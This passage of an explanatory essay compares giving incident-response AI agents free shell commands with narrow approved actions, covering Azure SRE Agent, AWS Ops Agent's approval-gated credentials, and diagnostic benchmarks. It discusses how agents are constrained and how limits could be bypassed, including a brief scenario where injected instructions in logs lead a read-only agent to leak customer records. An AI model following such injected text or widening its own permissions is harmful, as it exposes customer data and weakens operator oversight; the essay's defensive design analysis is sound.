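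The team's upkeep had been heavy partly because engineers read about fifty investigations a week by hand to find problems. But free commands shift some of the work to maintaining the notes and instructions the agent now depends on, which go out of date. sanchitmehta admits that two sessions can write conflicting notes into the same file, that old entries mislead the agent once a service changes, and that the team has no systematic solution. An agent can follow a stale note without any sign of trouble, unlike a broken tool, which usually returns an error that somebody notices.

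Upkeep, too, is mainly a reason to let the agent write its own commands when it investigates. An agent might need to read hundreds of things on Azure, but a team that wants only a few generic mitigations can maintain them well.

### From reading to repairing

The main argument for free changes is therefore that an agent can combine commands, and a lesser one is the knowledge built into models. In one demonstration, Microsoft's agent had to restore a web application's access to its database. It offered three approaches, from a quick one with weaker security to a slow one with the best, and said when each was suitable. The engineer chose the quick one, and the agent ran two `az` commands to open the database to public network access and add a firewall rule for Azure services. A list of generic mitigations would be unlikely to include that pair of commands, or the choice between it and two safer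 alternatives.

In a laboratory run in April 2026, Microsoft deliberately deployed a service with a memory limit of 20 MiB, and Kubernetes killed it before it wrote any logs. The agent inferred the cause from the exit code and the empty log, compared the limit with the 50 MiB the program normally uses, and raised it to 128 MiB. The service recovered in about four minutes. After an alert about one unhealthy service in the same session, the agent found three other workloads short of processor time and patched all four. It then filed an issue, which a coding agent used to draft a fix to the source files so that the next release would not reintroduce the fault.

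Free commands were convenient here but not essential. A narrow tool that sets a service's memory within a range would have repaired the first fault, and a similar tool for processor time would have repaired the second. The argument for free changes depends on how often incidents need repairs that nobody foresaw, such as the support ticket.

Microsoft still uses prepared procedures. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (Shamir_AbdulAziz, 2026) describes a general agent that adapts to new situations, alongside specialised agents that apply proven steps and safeguards to well-defined types of incident. Azure SRE Agent had handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously inside Microsoft over nine months, but that figure covers both approaches, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

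### Runbooks as files, and scripts written on the spot

When the team merged its specialists, it moved their knowledge into files that Microsoft, like AWS, calls skills. According to Microsoft's *Skills*, each one has a short description and any tools the author attaches. The agent sees all the descriptions and opens the file that seems to fit. It can keep five skills active at a time. Opening a sixth unloads the oldest, along with its tools, until the agent reads that file again.

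dchelupati (2025), in *Stop Running Runbooks at 3 am*, gives a simple example. The runbook is a plain text document with the same log queries and `az` commands that an engineer would run by hand during an outage. The agent finds the document when an alert arrives, runs the steps with read permissions, and emails the engineer its findings and a recommendation. A team can reuse the instructions it already has on its wiki, with no need to turn each one into code.

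Runbooks give the model information it did not learn in training, such as which of a company's services to check first. Such notes can save a lot of searching. On ServiceNow's platform, the agents that Bechard and colleagues allowed to keep notes cost 43.7% less per task. People who favour free commands like that the agent can also leave the runbook when the evidence points elsewhere.

Microsoft's team planned a stricter approach for steps that must happen in a fixed order. The idea grew out of an attempt to turn troubleshooting guides into code. Under the plan, which sanchitmehta described in December 2025, the model writes a short script that calls several tools in turn, the platform runs it, and the model sees only the final output. This reduces three exchanges with the model to one, and the team expected it to cut the extra context by 60% to 70%. Once the script starts, the model cannot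 skip a step or change the plan partway through.

The resulting script is like an executable runbook that the model has just written and nobody has tested. A deterministic script will carry out a wrong plan as exactly as a right one. Such scripts are also harder for models to write than single calls. In the simulated software company, Mak and colleagues found that 65% of the programs that called approved tools reported success, against 93% of the individual tool calls. They suggest that the programs had trouble with steps that failed partway through.

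### What Azure's agent still cannot do

The agent can run anything that `az` can run, subject to the permissions of its managed identity, an account that Azure creates for it. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes further limits:

- A delete or remove command returns an error and directs the user to Azure's website.
- The agent cannot run any command for Key Vault, the service in which customers store passwords and keys.
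- It checks for management locks, which customers place on important resources, and cannot modify a resource with a read-only lock.

These limits forbid a list of commands, so the agent can still reduce a service to zero copies, because that deletes nothing. Customers can add their own rules. An administrator can use the patterns in Microsoft's *Tool access policies* to block every `kubectl delete` or let chosen commands run without approval. An administrator can also install a script that overrides even a blocking rule.

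The run mode determines whether the agent asks before acting. In ReadOnly mode it never acts. In Review mode it runs read commands immediately but waits for an administrator to approve each change to Azure. In Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes*, which lists only Review and Autonomous, recommends Review for production incidents. New agents start in Review mode, but new incident response plans start in Autonomous mode, so customers who accept the defaults may get less supervision than Microsoft advises.

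When the managed identity lacks permission for a command, the agent gets an authorization error and shows a button that an administrator can click to lend their own permissions. The agent then reruns the command under the administrator's identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, a deep investigation uses the borrowed permissions for all its operations until the task ends, and then the agent returns to its own identity. In the earlier notation, the click enlarges $C$, and with a free shell $R$ grows by about as much, including actions the administrator did not have in mind.

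The shell runs in a separate virtual machine. Microsoft's *Security overview* explains that the agent's credentials stay outside that machine and that a proxy controls which addresses it can contact. In August 2026 Microsoft described the principle as restricting the agent's environment instead of the agent.

### The checkout outage with free commands

Suppose the shop gives its agent a shell and credentials to read everything in the payments system and change its settings and deployments. The shop also keeps the files that define its Kubernetes objects in a code repository. The agent can search this repository, and the edit at 02:48 did not change it.

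The alert reaches the agent at 03:04. It runs `kubectl get pods` and `kubectl describe pod` and sees that Kubernetes is killing the `checkout` containers for exceeding their memory limit. The release log again points to version 88, but this agent also checks the memory graph. Version 88's memory use was steady until shortly before 03:00, so the release is an unlikely cause.

Next the agent checks what else the pods depend on. The deployment names a ConfigMap, and at 03:07 the agent runs `kubectl diff` to compare the live copy with the file in the repository. Only the cache size differs. It is 256 MiB in the file and 2 GiB in the live copy, which is more than a pod's memory limit. The live copy also shows it was last edited at 02:48.

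At 03:09 the agent does a dry run of a `kubectl patch` command that changes this one setting, then runs it. Kubernetes waits longer and longer before it restarts a container that keeps crashing, so the agent also runs `kubectl rollout restart` to replace the pods straight away. Payments recover at 03:14, twelve minutes earlier than with approved actions, and nobody has to release version 88 again in the morning. Azure's list of forbidden commands would have allowed all of this, although in Review mode an engineer would have had to approve the patch and the restart.

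The restricted agent could have done the same with a tool to compare a ConfigMap with the repository and the restore tool that its engineers wanted afterwards, but they would have had to think of both before 03:00. In Microsoft's laboratory, the agent responded to the same symptom by raising the memory limit, which was set wrong there. The free shell also allowed that repair here, although the fault was the cache size. Raising the limit to 3 GiB would have stopped these crashes too, but only if the shop's machines had another 80 GiB of memory free.

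## Free investigation with restricted changes

In the invented outage, the agent with three approved repairs lost ten minutes because it could not compare a ConfigMap with a file. The agent with a shell made the comparison in one command, but it could also have rewritten any other setting in the payments system. To avoid both problems, some builders let the agent write its own commands to inspect nearly everything and restrict only what it can change.

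### Two answers to two questions

The best evidence for free commands comes from investigation, such as Microsoft's results with files and a shell, while the best arguments for approved actions concern changes, which are easier to rehearse and limit when the list of allowed changes is short. An engineer can accept both, since a wrong query usually does far less harm than a wrong change.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) support letting agents investigate freely in their survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. They conclude that agents with tools often beat assistants that only retrieve documents because the agents collect more evidence, not because they reason better about the same evidence.

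However, an agent that can look anywhere may still look in the wrong places. The survey describes Flow-of-Action, a system whose agents follow standard operating procedures. On a test system with injected faults, these agents located the fault in 64.01% of cases, compared with 35.50% for agents that chose every step themselves. This is a good reason to give an agent written runbooks, which it can follow without any limit on what it can read.

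The two sides still disagree about unforeseen repairs. Azure's agent wrote some of its changes itself, such as opening a database to a web application, and a design that restricts changes rules out some of these.

### Why the boundary belongs in the credentials

A builder can separate reading from changing with tools alone, as Google does with Actus. But if the agent also has a shell, the tool list no longer restricts anything, because a shell can run write commands as well as read commands. The restriction then has to be in the credentials ($C$ in the earlier notation).

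Credentials apply to every request, whether the agent sends it with `kubectl`, a Python script or a program the builder forgot about.

Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* describes a simple version for Kiro CLI, a command-line agent. The agent normally uses a read-only AWS role, an identity with set permissions that a person or program can assume temporarily. The user switches it to a role with more permissions when a task requires a change. An instruction such as "do not perform change operations" may prevent some mistakes, but the guide does not count it as a defence because a model may not follow it.

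This version's weakness is that the more powerful role is very broad. The role uses PowerUserAccess, a standard set of AWS permissions that covers almost everything except managing users and their rights. After the switch, the agent can change nearly anything until someone switches it back. AWS's own incident agent, by contrast, gets permission for one operation at a time.

### How AWS Ops Agent makes a change

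AWS Ops Agent (called DevOps Agent until late 2026) began as a tool for investigating incidents, and AWS at first advised customers to give it only read permissions. The agent runs any code it needs for an investigation in a small virtual machine used only for that investigation. According to AWS's *What's new*, a proxy allows the code to make only read calls to AWS. Customers can't lift this kind of restriction by granting more permissions, because AWS also enforces limits inside the agent. In *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, Takayama (2026) gave the agent administrator rights as a test, and it still could not save a file.

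On 25 August 2026 AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that change something are off by default. A repair goes through these steps:

1. An administrator creates a second role for changes, separate from the one the agent uses to investigate, and switches on agent actions.
2. After an investigation, the agent proposes an exact operation, the resource it would change and the steps for undoing it.
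3. An operator, the person using the agent, approves the operation. Every further change needs its own approval.
4. The agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resource.
5. The agent checks that the operation is safe to apply, runs it and then checks whether the problem has gone. AWS's audit log records the change under the name of the operator who approved it.

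The fourth step relies on a session policy, a second set of permissions that applies only to one set of temporary credentials. If $P$ is what the customer's role permits and $S$ is what the session policy permits, the credentials allow only what is in both:

$$C = P \cap S$$

The customer controls $P$, which AWS calls a ceiling. Many customers will probably use AWS's ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. It allows every operation on every resource, except in nine services that manage identities, accounts and credentials, where it allows only eight minor operations. For these customers, most of the restriction comes from $S$, which the agent can build only from AWS's curated list of operations for making changes. A customer can also write a narrower role, and operations outside it then fail even after approval.

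AWS also refuses three kinds of operation regardless of the agent's role or any approval. The agent won't delete resources, which an operator has to do with their own credentials. It won't change permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do, because it could then loosen its own restrictions. It also won't perform any operation that passes a role to another service, because it could start a server with a powerful role attached and use it to do things its own credentials forbid. The deletion ban affects every customer, but the other two refusals matter mainly to customers who write a broader policy, because the ready-made policy already excludes role passing and boundary changes.

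Before an approval, the agent can only read. Afterwards $R$ grows by one operation, so the blast radius for that session is roughly the harm that operation could do, and the operator has just seen what it is. By contrast, when Azure's agent borrows an administrator's permissions for a deep investigation, it keeps all of them until the task ends. Even for a single operation, though, permissions usually name the operation and the resource without limiting the values. If an operator approves a change from 4 servers to 6, the credentials may also allow a change to 0, so the operator relies on AWS's software to send the request exactly as it appeared on the screen.

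The extra steps can also fail. In October, AWS published a template for creating the second role, because directed actions could fail at the credentials step if the role lacked certain permissions. A team that had never rehearsed a directed action could have discovered this during an outage.

### Greenlight and the wait for approval

AWS announced a preview of a service called Greenlight on 1 December 2026. As Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, a company writes rules for its agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents can't break them. Unlike testing, which covers only the situations someone thought to test, a proof is supposed to cover every situation. AWS is aiming the service at companies whose agents are often held up waiting for human approval.

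In December, AWS still described Ops Agent as running nothing until a person approves, and Wheatley presents Greenlight as a general service for companies' own agents. If AWS combined the two, a proof could replace part of the approval by establishing, for example, that no action will ever open a database to the public internet. An operator would still have to judge whether adding a network route will end a particular outage.

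### A repaired route and a refused firewall rule

Within three days of the release, an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried directed actions on a demonstration system that AWS publishes for practice with network failures. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes two faults.

For the first, Takayama deleted the rule that let an application connect to its database. AWS keeps rules like this in a security group, a kind of firewall around a resource. The agent investigated and planned to add a rule, but it could not carry out the plan because AWS's curated list did not include the operation, `authorize_security_group_ingress`, even though the customer's role allowed it.

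The second fault was a missing route to a NAT gateway, which lets machines on a private network reach the internet. The agent planned to fix this with `CreateRoute`, which is on the list, and asked for approval. Takayama approved, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

The test covered only two faults on a demonstration system, so it shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how often the list will contain the right repair. The refusal does show that the list can omit an ordinary repair such as restoring a deleted firewall rule. Azure's agent added a firewall rule in Microsoft's own demonstration. AWS may have left the operation out because it can also open a database to the whole internet, and a permission that specifies only the operation and the security group would allow both changes.

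This list has the same drawback as the shop's list of three repairs. It is worse in one respect, because AWS's customers can only narrow it, while the shop's engineers can add a fourth repair the next day. Customers can at least see the session policy in the AWS console and find the gaps before an outage. The agent had also finished its investigation and written its plan before the refusal, so an engineer could have run the refused operation by hand.

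### Twenty-two systems, two of which can write

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by what it did during evaluation, regardless of what its designers intended. Fourteen gave advice, six chose their own queries but changed nothing, and two, Nissist and Stratus, made changes without asking for approval. None was evaluated with a person approving each change, which is how Ops Agent works.

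Nissist matches an incident to a company's troubleshooting guides, runs the steps its software supports, and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents. Stratus, one of the agents in the SREGym tests, has a separate repair agent that can make and undo changes, while its other agents can only read. Its designers tested it on benchmark systems, and its safety guarantee depends on certain assumptions, including that nobody else changes the system at the same time.

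Neither system has what the survey grades as the strongest evidence, a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects. The survey found only one such result in the wider literature, for Narya, an older system that predicts failures and acts in advance to protect virtual machines. Narya has fifteen months of production results, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to its narrow set of actions.

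The audit is better evidence of what researchers have tried than of what works. Narrow actions are easier to measure, so Narya's record doesn't show that a freer agent would have done worse. The 22 systems also don't include Google's AI Operator, Azure SRE Agent or AWS Ops Agent, whose makers have far more operating data than any academic team. But the audit shows that people outside those companies can check very little about agents that make changes, and a team has to consider that when deciding whether to grant write access.

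### What reading can expose

An agent that can't change anything can still do harm by disclosing information. By the end of July 2026, customers could let AWS's agent decrypt data and read stored files, database records and application parameters, which sometimes include passwords. In August AWS extended this option to every operation in its general read-only policy. Customers have to add these permissions themselves, and they have good reasons to do so, since a corrupt file or a wrong parameter can cause an outage.

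Anything the agent reads can end up in its findings, which Ops Agent shares in Slack, Microsoft Teams and ticketing systems, so a password in an error message could reach everyone in a channel. Prompt injection is also a risk, and Zhao and colleagues advise builders to treat logs and other telemetry as untrusted input. A read-only agent that followed an injected instruction could not delete the customer database, but it might copy customers' records into a ticket.

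Read access can let an agent make changes. Suppose the agent reads a stored password for the payments database and can reach the database over the network. It can then log in and change data, and AWS's permissions will not stop it, because the database checks only the password. In the notation, one successful read has enlarged $C$. Kubernetes's built-in `view` role guards against this by allowing reads of most objects in a namespace but not Secrets, which store passwords and keys.

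Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* reports AWS's general advice that companies should have the underlying services reject unauthorized requests "regardless of what the agent asks for", for example by limiting an agent to the records that the employee using it may see. That limit is harder to apply to an incident agent started by an alarm rather than an employee, so the team has to decide what the agent itself may read. A broker, software between the agent and the platform, can also remove secrets from results before the model receives them.

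### What reading can slow down

An agent's queries run on the same machines that serve customers. In one of AWS's examples, its agent gives advice on a badly organised table in DynamoDB, a database service. Every request has to scan the whole table, which takes 2.5 to 3.5 seconds and can lead DynamoDB to throttle (reject) requests. The agent recommends an index that avoids the scans. But `dynamodb:Scan` is among the read permissions that AWS customers can give the agent, so while investigating a slow table it could run the same operation that makes the table slow.

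The harm $h(a, s)$ of a read therefore depends on the state of the system, as the harm of a change does. A scan that goes unnoticed on a quiet afternoon may make customer requests fail when the database is near its limit. A builder can give the agent a budget of queries or data, or direct it to copies of the logs instead of the live database. Even for agents that only read, Zhao and colleagues want budgets, an audit trail, a rule for when to stop and typed tools. Their survey therefore supports separating reads from changes well, but it does not support giving an investigator a free shell.

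### Where a read ends

This design depends on sorting operations into reads and writes, which can be hard. In the July test, Takayama asked AWS's agent to count the events in a log table using Athena, a service that runs database queries on stored files. Counting looks like a read because it doesn't change the table, but Athena saves its answer as a file, and the agent had no permission to write one. The query ran for about 68 seconds and scanned about 6.25 GB before failing. Takayama suggested running such queries inside the agent's sandbox instead.

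Builders can mistake a command that can make changes for a read-only one. A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads, but it can call a stored function that deletes rows. An engineer can use `kubectl exec` to look at a file inside a container or to run any other program there. A filter that sorts commands by name would get some of these wrong. Restricting the agent's credentials is more reliable because the platform checks the operation rather than the command's text, but someone still has to decide which operations count as reads.

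Some useful diagnostic steps, such as a controlled change that tests a guess, are neither simply reading nor simply writing. Zhao and colleagues put health checks, replayed traffic and approved experiments in a separate category between the two. Replaying a failed payment might reveal the fault, or it might charge the customer twice. A team that allows such tests has to judge each one, but forbidding them all would make some faults harder to diagnose.

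### The checkout outage with restricted changes

Suppose the shop gives its agent a shell with credentials that can read everything in the payments system except Secrets. A gateway permits each change only after an engineer approves it.

The investigation goes as it did with free commands until 03:07, when the agent runs `kubectl diff` to compare the live ConfigMap with the file in the repository. Kubernetes rejects the command because it uses a dry run of an update, which changes nothing but requires the same permissions as a real update. The agent instead prints the live ConfigMap and compares it with the repository file using an ordinary program. By 03:08 it has found the cache size of 2 GiB.

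At 03:10 the agent requests permission to change that setting back to 256 MiB and restart `checkout`. The engineer sees the old value, the new value and the memory limit side by side, and approves both operations at 03:12. The gateway issues credentials that can edit only this ConfigMap and restart only this deployment. Kubernetes can't restrict the edit to a single setting in the ConfigMap, so the gateway also checks that the request matches what she approved. Payments recover at 03:17, three minutes later than with free commands and nine minutes earlier than with the three approved repairs.

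If the gateway's list had left out ConfigMap edits, as AWS's left out firewall rules, the engineer could have made the same change herself a minute or so later, using the agent's comparison. Most of the time saved in this example comes from finding the cause. But in both versions she has to be awake. If she sleeps through the page, payments stay down until somebody else answers it, while the agent with free commands would have restored them at 03:14.

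## What narrow tools cost in diagnosis

The shop's first agent blamed version 88 because its tools could look up recent releases but could not check whether the live settings still matched the repository. The shop can add a query for that the next day, but it is harder to estimate how often a failure will need a query that nobody wrote. It is also unclear whether agents that write their own queries find more causes overall, since they make mistakes that prepared queries would prevent.

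### Evidence that never reaches the agent

Whoever writes a prepared query decides in advance which data to search, which fields to return and often what counts as abnormal. This works well for failures like those the writer has seen, but a new failure may leave its evidence elsewhere. According to sanchitmehta, Microsoft's team kept running into such cases. Sometimes the logs pointed to several possible causes, or the fault was in code that recorded nothing. Other faults could be understood only by looking at the exact code change that caused them, as with the reordered input that Microsoft's models could no longer reuse.

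An agent that can read source code can retrieve the version that was running when the incident began and compare it with earlier ones. Where the code writes no logs, the agent can still work out what the program would have done.

If a program filters a system's measurements before anyone knows the cause, it may drop the one measurement that matters, and no later reasoning can recover it. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this general problem an evidence bottleneck in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (RCA stands for root cause analysis). *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a comparison of diagnostic agents, measures this in a system called DecompRCA, where an ordinary program picks at most 15 suspected causes and a language model ranks them. The list contained the true cause in 57.8% of cases, so even a perfect model could not have ranked it first more often than that. The three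 models tested ranked the true cause first in 24.4%, 28.9% and 32.2% of cases.

The models therefore fell well short even of that ceiling. Let $e$ be the share of incidents in which the decisive evidence reaches the model, and $u$ the share of those in which the model uses it correctly. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the share of incidents that the agent diagnoses correctly is

$$d = e \times u$$

For DecompRCA, $e$ is 0.578, and dividing the three scores by it gives $u$ between 0.42 and 0.56. A prepared query can lower $e$ when the failure is new, because it may not fetch the right evidence. It can also raise $u$, because its author has already done part of the analysis. Most experiments measure only one of these effects, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

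### From 45 to 75 percent at Microsoft

After Azure's agent moved to files and a shell, its success rate on new kinds of incident reportedly rose from 45% to 75%, as judged by on-call engineers. This is the easiest result for advocates of free investigation to cite.

The team changed many other things in the same period. The workspace gave the agent source code to read as well as a shell, and each investigation now began with a map of the customer's resources and a list of the systems the agent could reach. The agent could also split an investigation among several sub-agents. The team also had the agent find the errors that were stalling investigations midway, and cut those errors by more than 80% in two weeks. sanchitmehta doesn't say whether this came before the second score, give the number of incidents, or mention a comparison group of incidents that the old agent kept handling. The later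 incidents may have been easier.

The old agent could also already run any `az` or `kubectl` command, so it was not limited to narrow tools. Engineers had mostly prepared log queries and procedures for known failures, so the gain came at least partly from giving the agent more to read. A narrow tool that searched the source code might have produced some of the same improvement, but nobody knows how much because Microsoft deliberately did not build one.

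Even so, the result is relevant to $e$ in a way that most laboratory tests are not, because it concerns real incidents that nobody had prepared for, and the explanation fits cases the team can point to, such as the reordered input. It is good evidence that prepared queries and telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces a system produces) left out things the agent needed, but poor evidence for the size of the effect.

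### The trouble with invented queries

Microsoft's teams had written log queries in advance because models invented table names and columns. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why such queries are hard for models to write. It examined 92 of Microsoft's troubleshooting guides, which are written runbooks for diagnosis, and found 405 query templates that averaged 26.6 lines, with the longest at 109. The templates are in Kusto Query Language, which models know less well than SQL or Python.

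Models made mistakes even when given the right template. Some rewrote the query instead of using it. Others left out a condition or a whole sub-query, or mishandled the special characters in a search pattern. Some of these errors harm a diagnosis more than others. A query that names a nonexistent table returns an error, and the agent can try again, using some extra time and tokens. A query that omits a condition or runs on the wrong cluster may return plausible numbers. If the shop's agent looked at `checkout` on a test cluster by mistake, it would find no crashes and might look for the fault elsewhere.

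Mao and colleagues dealt with this by turning each template into a small function, so the agent supplies only values such as a time range. A language model extracts the functions from the guides. It got 251 of 258 right, and all seven failures involved special characters. In tests on 80 past incidents, the functions generally helped weaker models more, raising the success rate by 10.6 percentage points with both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 2.5 with GPT-4.1 and 3.1 with Grok-3.

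The agent in this test could still write its own log queries and run Python, so the prepared functions did not limit what it could investigate. They saved it from rewriting queries that engineers had already got right. Nobody has compared this remedy on the same incidents with sanchitmehta's, which is to let the agent read the source code. An agent could also use both, with functions for the queries an organisation runs every week and the source code to help with the rest.

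### What Google gained from prepared checks

The best evidence for curated diagnosis comes from Google, where engineers used to search separate dashboards during an outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Investigation Dashboards, a system that assembles one page of evidence for each incident. Product teams have built more than a hundred troubleshooters for it, each checking for particular symptoms in one area, and the system runs them in parallel. The average time to mitigation fell by about 44% for the incidents it supports.

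This is a better measure than a test score because it reflects how long users waited for relief. But it covers only incidents with prebuilt checks. The saving across all incidents is 44% multiplied by the supported incidents' share of total mitigation time. If that share were a quarter, the overall saving would be 11%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give the share or explain how they calculated the 44%, so other improvements may have contributed. They also credit machine learning with raising the number of findings by 195%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the extra findings were useful.

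Google has firmer evidence for a feature called Incident Hypothesis. A language model reads monitoring anomalies, logs, playbooks and records of similar past incidents, then gives the engineer one likely cause and some steps for checking it. In Google's A/B tests, which compared cases with and without the feature, the average time to mitigation was 10% lower with it. This number is smaller but more trustworthy, because the comparison rules out most other explanations.

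Both figures compare prepared help with an engineer who has less help, not with an agent that writes its own queries, so they are not evidence that narrow tools find more than wide ones. They do show that engineers can save a great deal of time by preparing for common questions. AI Alert, the Google system that adds context to an alert before an engineer sees it, has about two minutes to work, which leaves little time for exploring.

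### Agents with a procedure and agents without

People usually cite Flow-of-Action, a system whose agents follow standard operating procedures, as evidence that free-form agents need guidance. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it by injecting 90 faults of nine types, such as overloaded processors and lost network packets, into a demonstration shop of more than ten services. The free-form agent used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool, with no plan.

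The quoted scores, 64.01% for Flow-of-Action and 35.50% for the free-form agent, are averages of two measures. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, Flow-of-Action scored 70.89% for locating the fault and 57.12% for naming its type, while the free-form agent scored 47.67% and 23.33%. An agent could name up to three causes and lost a tenth of a point for each wrong one. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the averages were 54.06% and 19.17%. When Pei and colleagues removed the procedures from the GPT-3.5 version of Flow-of-Action, its average fell to 15.39%, below the free-form agent's, so the extra agents that check and advise the main one did not help without the procedures.

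According to *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the alert in the original set-up names the type of fault, which determines the procedure the agent receives. Its researchers withheld the type when they ran Flow-of-Action on newer models, because it would have given away part of the answer. Real alerts usually describe a symptom, such as failing payments, and the engineer has to work out what kind of fault is behind it. Pei and colleagues' results may therefore show how well an agent can follow the right procedure once it has it, but not how well it can do the harder job of choosing one.

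The agent also wrote and ran its own code for each procedure, so it was not restricted to prepared queries. It could write a new procedure when no stored one matched. The comparison supports written runbooks, which a team can give to an agent with a shell as easily as to one with narrow tools.

StepFly, by Mao and colleagues, enforces procedures much more strictly. It turns a guide into a flowchart in advance, and a scheduler hands out one step at a time, so the agent cannot skip ahead. On the 80 Microsoft incidents, it succeeded in 94% of runs with GPT-4.1, compared with 71% for a ReAct agent and 80% for TaskWeaver, a Microsoft framework in which one agent plans and another writes code. The ReAct agent often stopped halfway through or wrote a wrong query, and TaskWeaver often carried out the wrong steps.

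All three agents followed the same guides, which experienced engineers had revised beforehand, so the result shows the benefit of enforcing a guide, not of having one. The test also favoured enforcement because every incident had a matching guide and a run counted as a success only if the agent reached the same conclusion as the human label by the same path. An agent that skipped steps and went straight to the right answer would have failed.

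One of the guides shows how the agent would handle a new failure. The agent checks for a known error, then for a recent code change, then for a fault in another service that the affected one depends on. If it finds none of these, it calls in an engineer without having reached a conclusion. About 73% of the incidents under this guide came from the other service, so the guide covered the most common cause. Microsoft now runs a prototype of StepFly hundreds of times a week, and Mao and colleagues report a drop of about 34% in the median time to mitigation, but they don't describe a control group.

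A good collection of procedures helps only if the agent opens the right one. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) compares giving the agent general procedures for a category of fault with giving it three successful past investigations with similar symptoms. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, procedures scored higher on one of the benchmark's measures (0.61 against 0.58) and lower on another (0.39 against 0.48). The benefit also varied with the model and the system. Because different faults can produce the same symptoms, a past case that looks similar may lead the agent to skip the check it needs.

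### Free code against prepared analysis

Luo and colleagues ran the cleanest test of wide against narrow tools for diagnosis. They took 375 recorded failures from three demonstration systems and gave every version of the agent access to the same metrics. One version could only write Python. The others had some or all of 24 prepared tools, of three kinds. Reading tools fetch measurements and simple averages, analysis tools look for anomalies and related changes, and diagnostic tools return a ranked list of suspects. The table lists four Qwen models in order of capability and shows how often each put the right service first.

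| Model | Python only | Reading tools | Reading and analysis tools | All prepared tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 45.2% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 78.0% |

The three weaker models did better with every set of prepared tools than with Python, but the strongest model did best with Python. Its next best score was 83.6%, with the diagnostic and reading tools together. With the diagnostic tools alone, it scored 82.8%, about ten cases in 375 behind Python, but took 36 seconds per case instead of 89 and cost less than half as much.

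The kind of narrow tool therefore matters a lot for a strong model. Tools that only fetch data were the worst choice, 33 points behind Python. On the largest system, which has 64 services and around 200 metrics per failure, an agent with only these tools never considered the true cause in 30% of runs. Such an agent has to choose which metrics to look at, while an agent that writes Python can scan them all in one program. Many catalogues of narrow tools consist mainly of data-fetching tools because they are the easiest to write.

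More tools did not always help. The diagnostic tools usually ranked the right service first, but when the strongest model also had analysis tools, it sometimes rejected the correct answer. In one case, the diagnostic tools correctly identified a slow login service as the cause. The agent then saw an unusual memory reading in the payment service, decided that the slow logins were only a consequence, and blamed payments. With both sets of tools, the model abandoned a correct first suspect in 9.3% of runs and corrected a wrong one in 3.8%.

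Python also gave no advantage in naming the type of fault. The strongest model named the right type in 41.4% of cases with Python and 49.0% with all the prepared tools. With Python, it never identified a disk fault and usually mistook disk faults for an overloaded processor, the symptom they tend to produce.

The experiment holds $e$ roughly constant because every version of the agent could reach the same metrics, so it measures how well a model uses evidence that people have already collected. It leaves out the other evidence a free investigation could reach, such as source code, logs and live settings. It also covers only five types of fault and one family of models. On familiar faults, a strong model does nearly as well with prepared diagnostic tools as with code it writes itself, and the advantage of a shell on unfamiliar faults has to come from reaching other evidence.

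### Do better models change the result?

Guidance seems to matter less as models improve. Pei and colleagues used models that OpenAI introduced in 2023. The strongest model in Luo and colleagues' test, from 2026, did not need prepared tools to find the faulty service. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* also finds that, with newer models, simple programs around a model diagnose better than agents that researchers crafted for the task. One exception is that GPT-4o gained as much from prepared queries as its much smaller relative did.

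Letting an agent write its own commands does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, however. RCA-Agent, which writes its own analysis code, found the cause in 32.2%, 34.4% and 63.3% of the cases in the same comparison, depending on the model. Part of the problem was RCA-Agent's own program, which discards any output longer than 16,384 tokens after two tries. One model often printed whole tables and lost 16% of its steps this way.

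Clark and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on live systems in two agents. Stratus has custom tools for querying metrics, traces and service dependencies, while Claude Code found the monitoring systems by itself and wrote its own requests to them. Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of problems correctly and Stratus 61.5%. Adding unrelated disturbances to the systems made both do worse, but the gap stayed at 11 points. Stratus was faster, averaging under two minutes per diagnosis against nearly five, and used about half as many tokens, because its tools pass on only what seems relevant.

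These are whole agents that also differ in their instructions and in how they divide the work, so the 11 points do not measure the tools alone. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven scaffoldings, the programs that turn a model into an agent, on one software task, some with typed tools and some with a command line. Some scaffoldings cost 5 to 28 times as much as others, while typed tools and the command line each failed in three of 19 runs. Agents also did not reliably use the tools they had, and only six of 21 runs used the attached typed tools and nothing else. A comparison of interfaces can therefore end up measuring other differences between agents. Mak and colleagues kept the model and the main instructions the same and found an advantage for the shell, but they tested office work.

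### What a diagnosis does for the repair

For read-only diagnosis, these results favour letting a strong model write its own commands, with prepared checks for the questions that come up every week. The agent can run those checks first and investigate further if they don't explain the incident. A weak model should rely mostly on the prepared tools. A team can test whether its model is strong enough to investigate freely by replaying its own past incidents with both designs, although incidents that resemble its runbooks will bias the comparison towards the runbooks.

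The experiments provide almost no evidence on which tools an agent should have for changing a system. StepFly's agents only read, and engineers decide on the repair. Google's two results come from tools that inform people, and Luo and colleagues worked with recordings. In their survey, Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own.

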